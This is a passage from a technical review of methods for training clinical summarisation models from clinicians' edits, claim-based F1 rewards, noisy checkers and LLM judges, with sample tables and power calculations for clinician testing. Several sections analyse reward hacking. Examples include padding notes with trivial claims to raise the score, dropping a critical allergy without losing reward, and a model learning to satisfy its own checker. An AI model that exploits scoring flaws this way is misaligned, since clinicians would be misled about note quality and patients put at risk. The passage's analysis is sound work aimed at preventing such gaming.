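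People who edit a text may still leave errors in it. *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (2022), which was not about medicine, found that editing a ready-made summary did not help when the summary contained inaccurate information. A draft that a doctor signs unchanged is even weaker evidence of quality, because the draft may be excellent or the doctor may not have read it.

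One remedy is to give no weight to words the clinician left unchanged unless a separate check has found the note complete. The model would then learn only from what the clinician changed, and training would have to replay earlier examples to preserve its other skills. This wastes some good text but is safer than rewarding the model for omissions.

### Sorting edits before training

A developer also has to separate corrections from changes made for other reasons. Clinicians may edit a note to follow house style or to support a bill, and in a hurry they may delete a clumsy sentence that contains an important fact. Yao and colleagues already recommended separating corrections of errors from personal preferences, and the method by Jeong and colleagues is a good basis for doing so. A practical procedure would be:

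1. Split each edited note into single edits, each made for one reason.
2. Compare every clinical change with the source the model had, and exclude changes that the source does not support.
3. Set aside changes that affect only wording or layout, unless clinicians at several hospitals make the same ones.
4. Check the unchanged text for missing facts, using a list drawn from the source.
5. Have a clinician review a sample of the sorted edits, along with every deletion of a diagnosis, medicine, allergy or planned test.

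Applied to the woman with pneumonia, the procedure might give these results:

| Edit | Likely reason | Use in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes "because of a dry cough" | The record gives a different reason | Yes |
| Adds the repeat kidney test | The draft omitted it | Yes |
| Adds a potassium result from that morning | The model never received the result | No |
| Changes "day 5" to "D5" | House style | Only for that hospital |
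| Adds "acute kidney injury" | More precise diagnosis, or billing | After a clinician's review |
| Deletes "She went home on day 5" | Unclear, perhaps haste | After a clinician's review |

Software can do much of the sorting, but it is less reliable at identifying edits that reflect personal preference. The GPT-5.5 tagger that Jeong and colleagues built agreed with nurse practitioners on whether an edit was clinical in 75% of cases. For edits to one model's drafts, it agreed with clinicians 78% of the time on whether the source supported the change. It agreed on whether an edit reflected personal preference in only 13 of 25 cases, and the nurse practitioners were unanimous in just 16. When the edits tagged as personal were removed too, some of the gains from training shrank, perhaps because the tagger had discarded useful corrections.

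Jeong and colleagues exclude an edit by restoring the draft's original wording, which supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to write. If the doctor deleted a medicine because the patient had stopped taking it, this restores a statement that matches the record but is out of date. With SALT, a developer could instead give the disputed words a weight of zero, so that training neither rewards nor penalises them.

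## Automated checks as rewards, and the final test by clinicians

Clinicians' labels become less useful as the model changes. Clinicians can make better use of their time by defining what a good note must contain, letting software check every new note against that standard, and reviewing only a sample of the results. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) divides the work this way for evaluation: clinicians define the key facts, and several language models vote on whether a summary includes them. An automated check can also supply the reward in training, but the model may learn to exploit the check's errors.

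### Rewarding claims

Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, trained a note-writing model at Oracle Health without any clinicians' labels. GPT-4o first split each conversation between doctor and patient into claims, short statements that contain one fact each. The model in training, Llama 3.1 8B, then wrote three notes on the conversation. A tool called DocLens used GPT-4o to split each note into claims too, and compared the two lists in both directions:

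$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{source claims that the note contains}}{\text{all source claims}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{note claims that the source supports}}{\text{all note claims}}$$

Recall measures completeness and precision measures correctness. The reward is ten times their F1 score:

$$r = 10 \times \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

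To turn rewards into training, the team used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares notes on the same source with one another. For $k$ notes $y_1, \dots, y_k$ on a source $x$, with an average reward of $\bar r$, training raises

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} (r_j - \bar r)\, \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)$$

Training makes notes with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The method needs no reward model because DocLens supplies the scores directly.

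The record of the woman with pneumonia contains about nine claims: her age and sex, the pneumonia, the antibiotics, her worsened kidney function, the stopped ramipril, the reason for stopping it, the discharge on day 5, the repeat blood test and the later decision about ramipril. The original draft contains five of them, plus the false claim about the cough. The table compares this draft with two other versions.

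| Note | Precision | Recall | F1 | Reward | Difference from average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original draft | 5/6 | 5/9 | 0.67 | 6.7 | −0.4 |
| Without the cough | 5/5 | 5/9 | 0.71 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| With the cough and the blood test | 6/7 | 6/9 | 0.75 | 7.5 | +0.4 |

Training would push the model towards the third note, including its false mention of a cough, because GRPO rewards or penalises a note as a whole. As with preference pairs, the model would have learned nothing about the blood test from the comparison if all three notes had left it out.

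On the 200 conversations the team had set aside for testing, recall rose from 0.646 to 0.692 and precision from 0.844 to 0.899. On ACI-Bench, a separate collection of clinic dialogues, recall rose from 0.652 to 0.697 and precision from 0.886 to 0.908. These gains are modest. Some improvement was to be expected because DocLens produced both the rewards and the test scores.

Jhaveri and colleagues also had GPT-5, rather than clinicians, compare the notes from before and after training. GPT-5 chose the trained model's notes more often for completeness and brevity. For factuality it chose each model's notes almost equally often, although the paper's abstract claims an advantage there too. The prompt identified the trained model's note and always put it second, so the comparison was not blinded. Without ratings by clinicians, it is unclear whether a doctor would notice any difference.

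### What an F1 score leaves out

Suppose a conversation contains 40 claims. One note includes 24 of them and no unsupported statements, so its precision is 1.0 and its recall is 0.6. Another includes 30 of them and ten unsupported statements, so its precision and recall are both 0.75. Both notes have an F1 of 0.75 and would earn the same reward, even though the first omits 16 claims and the second contains ten unsupported statements.

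The score also gives every claim equal weight, whatever it is about. A note with 30 of the 40 claims and no errors has an F1 of 0.857. If the model drops the patient's penicillin allergy and adds two pleasantries about a holiday, the note contains 31 claims and its F1 rises to 0.873. Telling GPT-4o to extract only clinical facts would remove the holiday from the list, but a normal temperature would still count as much as the allergy.

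Adding trivial facts to a note can raise its precision without correcting any errors. If 27 of a note's 30 claims are supported, its precision is 0.90. Adding ten true but unimportant claims raises that to 0.925, even though the three unsupported claims remain.

A developer can reduce these problems by weighting the claims. If $w_c$ is the weight of claim $c$, and $e_c$ is 1 when the note contains the claim and 0 when it doesn't, then

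$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, e_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

Suppose 4 of the 40 claims are critical, 16 are supporting and 20 are peripheral, with weights of 10, 2 and 0.5. Omitting the allergy then lowers recall by 12 percentage points, while omitting a peripheral fact lowers it by 0.6. The model would have to add all 20 peripheral facts to make up for omitting the allergy. Unsupported statements need weights too, so that a wrong dose lowers the reward more than a wrong weekday does.

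Even with weights, a model can omit one fact and make up the score by including many others. A minimum recall can prevent this. Jhaveri and colleagues tested a similar rule that gave no reward to any note with an F1 below 0.6. It shortened training from three passes through the data to two but hardly changed the final scores. The original draft about the woman with pneumonia would have passed, with an F1 of 0.67. A minimum recall of, say, 0.7 would reject that draft, but in a longer note the model could reach 0.7 by including trivial facts. Giving no reward to any note that lacks a critical claim is safer.

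Under this rule, when all the notes on a conversation lack a critical claim, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from them. The developer can generate more notes until one includes the claim, or ask a clinician to add it to a note and use the result as an example for supervised fine-tuning. The rule also depends on a good list of critical claims, and the physician who reviewed such grades for Fox and colleagues initially agreed with only one in ten. Clinicians should therefore write the grading criteria and check a sample of the grades before training starts. Jhaveri and colleagues suggested involving clinicians in setting thresholds but did not try it.

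### Preference pairs from an unreliable checker

Researchers can also use claims to build preference pairs for DPO. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, VERI-DPO. Its checker is a medical language model trained to predict clinicians' labels. The training data was part of an existing dataset in which clinicians had labelled 13,070 statements from brief hospital courses as supported by the record, contradicted by it or not settled by it.

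Llama 3.1 8B then wrote eight summaries for each of 2,160 extracts from 72 patients' records. The checker labelled every claim, and each summary got a score of

$$U = n_{\text{sup}} - 3\,n_{\text{con}} - 0.5\,n_{\text{uns}} + 0.25 \min(n, 12) - \text{penalties}$$

where $n_{\text{sup}}$, $n_{\text{con}}$ and $n_{\text{uns}}$ count the supported, contradicted and unsettled claims and $n$ is their total. The penalties are for repetition and for comments about the summary itself. The team kept a pair only if the preferred summary scored at least two points higher and the two summaries differed by no more than six claims. The preferred summary could have at most two claims marked as contradicted, while the rejected one needed at least one that the checker had marked with high confidence. This left 1,513 pairs.

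The checker was inaccurate on single claims. About 29% of its high-confidence flags were correct, and they caught 18% of the contradicted claims. The pairs were still useful because the preferred summaries averaged 0.5 flagged claims and the rejected ones averaged 4.8. A summary with five flags is probably worse than one with none, even if most of the flags are wrong.

The team tested the result on 120 extracts from 20 other patients.

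| | Before training | After VERI-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contradicted claims, according to the checker | 10.7% | 1.9% |
| Contradicted claims, according to GPT-4o | 11.6% | 6.4% |
| Supported claims per summary, according to GPT-4o | 12.0 | 14.6 |
| Average length in characters | 1,855 | 2,159 |

The improvement was much larger by the checker's own count, which suggests that the model partly learned to score well with the checker rather than to make fewer errors. But the summaries did not become shorter or less informative. Supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred summaries barely helped, and GPT-4o still counted 10.0% of claims as contradicted.

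The rules about claim counts seem to matter. When Liu and colleagues removed them and the penalties for repetition, the preferred summaries had on average 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected ones. Models trained on those pairs repeated themselves about five times as much as those trained with the full method. Their summaries also had fewer supported claims and a higher share of contradicted ones, according to GPT-4o.

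Two researchers then compared 50 pairs of summaries from before and after training without knowing which was which. In their 100 verdicts on factual accuracy, they preferred the trained model 56 times and the original 18 times. For preserving important information, the split was 47 to 20. Both researchers were experts in medical text generation, not practising clinicians, so doctors have still not tested the model.

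On 1,000 later patients, the improvement was much smaller. The share of claims that GPT-4o judged contradicted fell from 11.2% to 10.2%. The summaries shrank slightly, from 153 to 147 words, but still had about ten claims each. Two thirds of the trained model's summaries still had at least one claim that GPT-4o considered contradicted or unsettled. These patients came from the same hospital system as the training data, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do elsewhere.

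A summary can also leave out important claims while the number of claims stays the same. For example, the count wouldn't change if a summary about the woman with pneumonia replaced the blood test with her room number.

### Preference pairs from revised drafts

Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, made preference pairs by having a model correct its own drafts. The model wrote discharge instructions for patients from a brief hospital course, and a detector marked phrases that the source did not seem to support. The model revised those phrases and the detector checked the new version, repeating until the detector found nothing more or the process reached a limit. The team then used DPO to train the model to prefer the revised text to the first draft.

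Clinicians who didn't know which model had written which text counted the unsupported and wrong statements. For Llama 3.1 8B, the training reduced the total from 29 to 15. Unsupported statements fell from 21 to 7, but statements that contradicted the source stayed at 8. Revising a draft at the time of use, with the same detector but without the training, had reduced the contradictions to 1, so the training did not reproduce all the gains from revision. Supervised fine-tuning on clinicians' own instructions raised the total to 57. The clinicians who wrote those instructions probably knew things that were not in the hospital course, as with the edits that Jeong and colleagues studied.

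The test was small. The number of texts is not given with the results, but the quality scores are all consistent with two clinicians rating 20 texts. For two other models, a single clinician counted the errors, which fell from 26 to 13 for one and from 15 to 13 for the other.

It is harder to tell whether the trained model simply wrote less, because the main results include neither the length of the texts nor a count of omissions. The clinicians' average score for relevance rose from 3.23 to 3.90, which would be surprising if the texts had little content left. The revision instructions also told the model to add important facts missing from the draft. But the detector only marked text already in the draft, so Seethakantha and colleagues would need a separate count to show that nothing important was left out.

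### How well LLM judges match clinicians

A developer could replace claim counts with an LLM judge's scores for each note on the PDSQI-9, which rates summaries of long records on nine qualities. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* compared several LLM judges' scores with those of seven physicians on 40 test summaries.

| Judge | ICC with the physicians |
| --- | --- |
| o3-mini, with five examples in the prompt | 0.818 |
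| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.762 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.733 |
| GPT-4o | 0.730 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.332 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on physicians' scores | 0.560 |

An evaluation by o3-mini took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents, compared with about ten minutes and $50 for a physician. Its ICC of 0.818 with the physicians isn't directly comparable to the 0.867 they reached among themselves, because the physicians' figure is for the average of seven raters, while o3-mini's is for the average of two sets of scores, the median of seven physicians and the median of seven o3-mini runs. Under the formula for averaged ratings, 0.818 corresponds to an agreement of 0.69 between those two sets.

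For comparison, the physicians' data imply that a second panel of seven physicians would agree with the first at about 0.87, and a single additional physician at about 0.65. The best judge is therefore roughly as good as one more physician and clearly worse than another panel. In the study, replacing one of the seven physicians with the judge hardly changed the overall ICC, which is consistent with this.

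Three details make the result less reassuring for training. First, according to *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, half of the 200 summaries prepared for the project came from weaker models that were told to make mistakes. Distinguishing those from good summaries is much easier than ranking three drafts by the same model. Second, the ICC seems to pool the scores for all the items, since its confidence interval (0.772 to 0.854) is too narrow for only 40 data points. It therefore doesn't show how well the judge scored "thorough", the item that covers omissions, which LLM judges often miss. Third, o3-mini tended to be lenient: its scores usually matched the physicians' or were one point higher.

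The team tried to correct this leniency in the smaller judges with DPO. The preferred answer contained the physicians' median scores, and the rejected answer had scores one point higher. A hospital with a few hundred ratings could train a judge this way and then use it to score any number of notes.

A judge can be unreliable even with a good list of criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested a small Qwen model as a judge on 493 pairs of answers to health questions. A model wrote each pair, with one answer meant to meet a physician's criterion and the other meant to violate it. The judge changed its verdict in the expected way in only 37.7% of pairs. Some answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, and a larger judge would probably have scored better. Still, any judge is worth testing this way before its scores are used as a reward,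 with notes from which a clinician has removed a critical fact.

### Designing the final test

Clinicians who had no part in the training need to test the trained model, however good its automated scores are. The physicians who labelled the data or wrote the criteria would favour notes that follow their own habits. LLaMA-Clinic's test used separate physicians but did not compare the trained model with the version from before the physicians' feedback, which is the most important comparison. Both versions should use the same prompt, temperature and length limit.

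Before the test, the developer should fix the cases, settings and analysis, as Liu and colleagues did for their 1,000 later patients. Otherwise the developer may be tempted to try several versions of the model and report the one that happened to do best.

The test should measure more than which note clinicians prefer:

- **Omissions by severity.** A clinician lists the critical and supporting facts in the source before seeing either note. The raters then mark which ones each note lacks, and the report gives the number of notes with at least one critical omission.
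- **Harm.** Two clinicians, who don't know which model wrote the note, judge what could happen if nobody corrected each serious error.
- **Editing time.** Clinicians correct a note until they would sign it, with the source at hand. Another clinician then looks for remaining errors, since a doctor who overlooks a missing allergy finishes sooner than one who adds it.
- **Another site.** Some of the cases and raters come from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training.

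Serious harm is rare, so even a large test can miss it. If reviewers find no dangerous error in 533 notes, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/533$, or one note in 180. At that rate, a hospital that produces 100 summaries a day could have a dangerous error every other day, so it would need to keep checking samples after the model goes into use.

### How many comparisons the test needs

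Suppose that clinicians would prefer the trained model's note in 57% of all cases in which they have a preference. This is about the share that GPT-4o's one-liners won in the emergency study by Golchini and colleagues. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate $p$, at the usual 5% level of significance, the test needs about this many comparisons without ties:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

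For $p = 0.57$, the numerator is $0.98 + 0.416 = 1.396$. Dividing by 0.07 gives 19.9, and squaring that gives just under 400. The table shows how quickly this number grows as the difference shrinks, and how many cases the developer needs if a quarter of the comparisons are ties.

| True win rate | Comparisons without ties | Cases needed with 25% ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 780 | 1,040 |
| 57% | 400 | 533 |
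| 60% | 195 | 260 |
| 65% | 85 | 113 |

The emergency study had only 88 comparisons without ties. If the true win rate were 57%, a study of that size would detect a significant difference only about one time in four. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that physicians had no preference.

At the $40 per pair from the earlier budget example, 533 comparisons would cost about $21,000, almost as much as the training labels in that example. Counting omissions and measuring editing time would cost extra, though the developer could do both on a smaller random sample.

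If several clinicians rate each case, the test needs fewer cases but not fewer ratings, because verdicts on the same case are not independent. If two raters' verdicts on the same case have a correlation of 0.4, the test needs about 560 untied ratings on 280 cases to be as informative as 400 independent ones. Dividing the 533 cases equally between two hospitals leaves about 200 untied comparisons at each, which is enough to detect a win rate of 60% at either hospital but not one of 57%.

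The same cases can also show whether critical omissions became rarer. Suppose 30% of the earlier model's notes and 20% of the trained model's notes lack a critical fact. If these omissions occur independently, exactly one of the two notes would lack such a fact in about 200 of the 533 cases, and it would be the earlier model's note in 63% of them. About 110 such cases are enough to detect a split that uneven, so a full count of omissions would probably reveal the improvement. The count could also show that clinicians prefer the trained model's notes even though more of them lack a critical fact. The developer should decide before the test to count that result as a failure.
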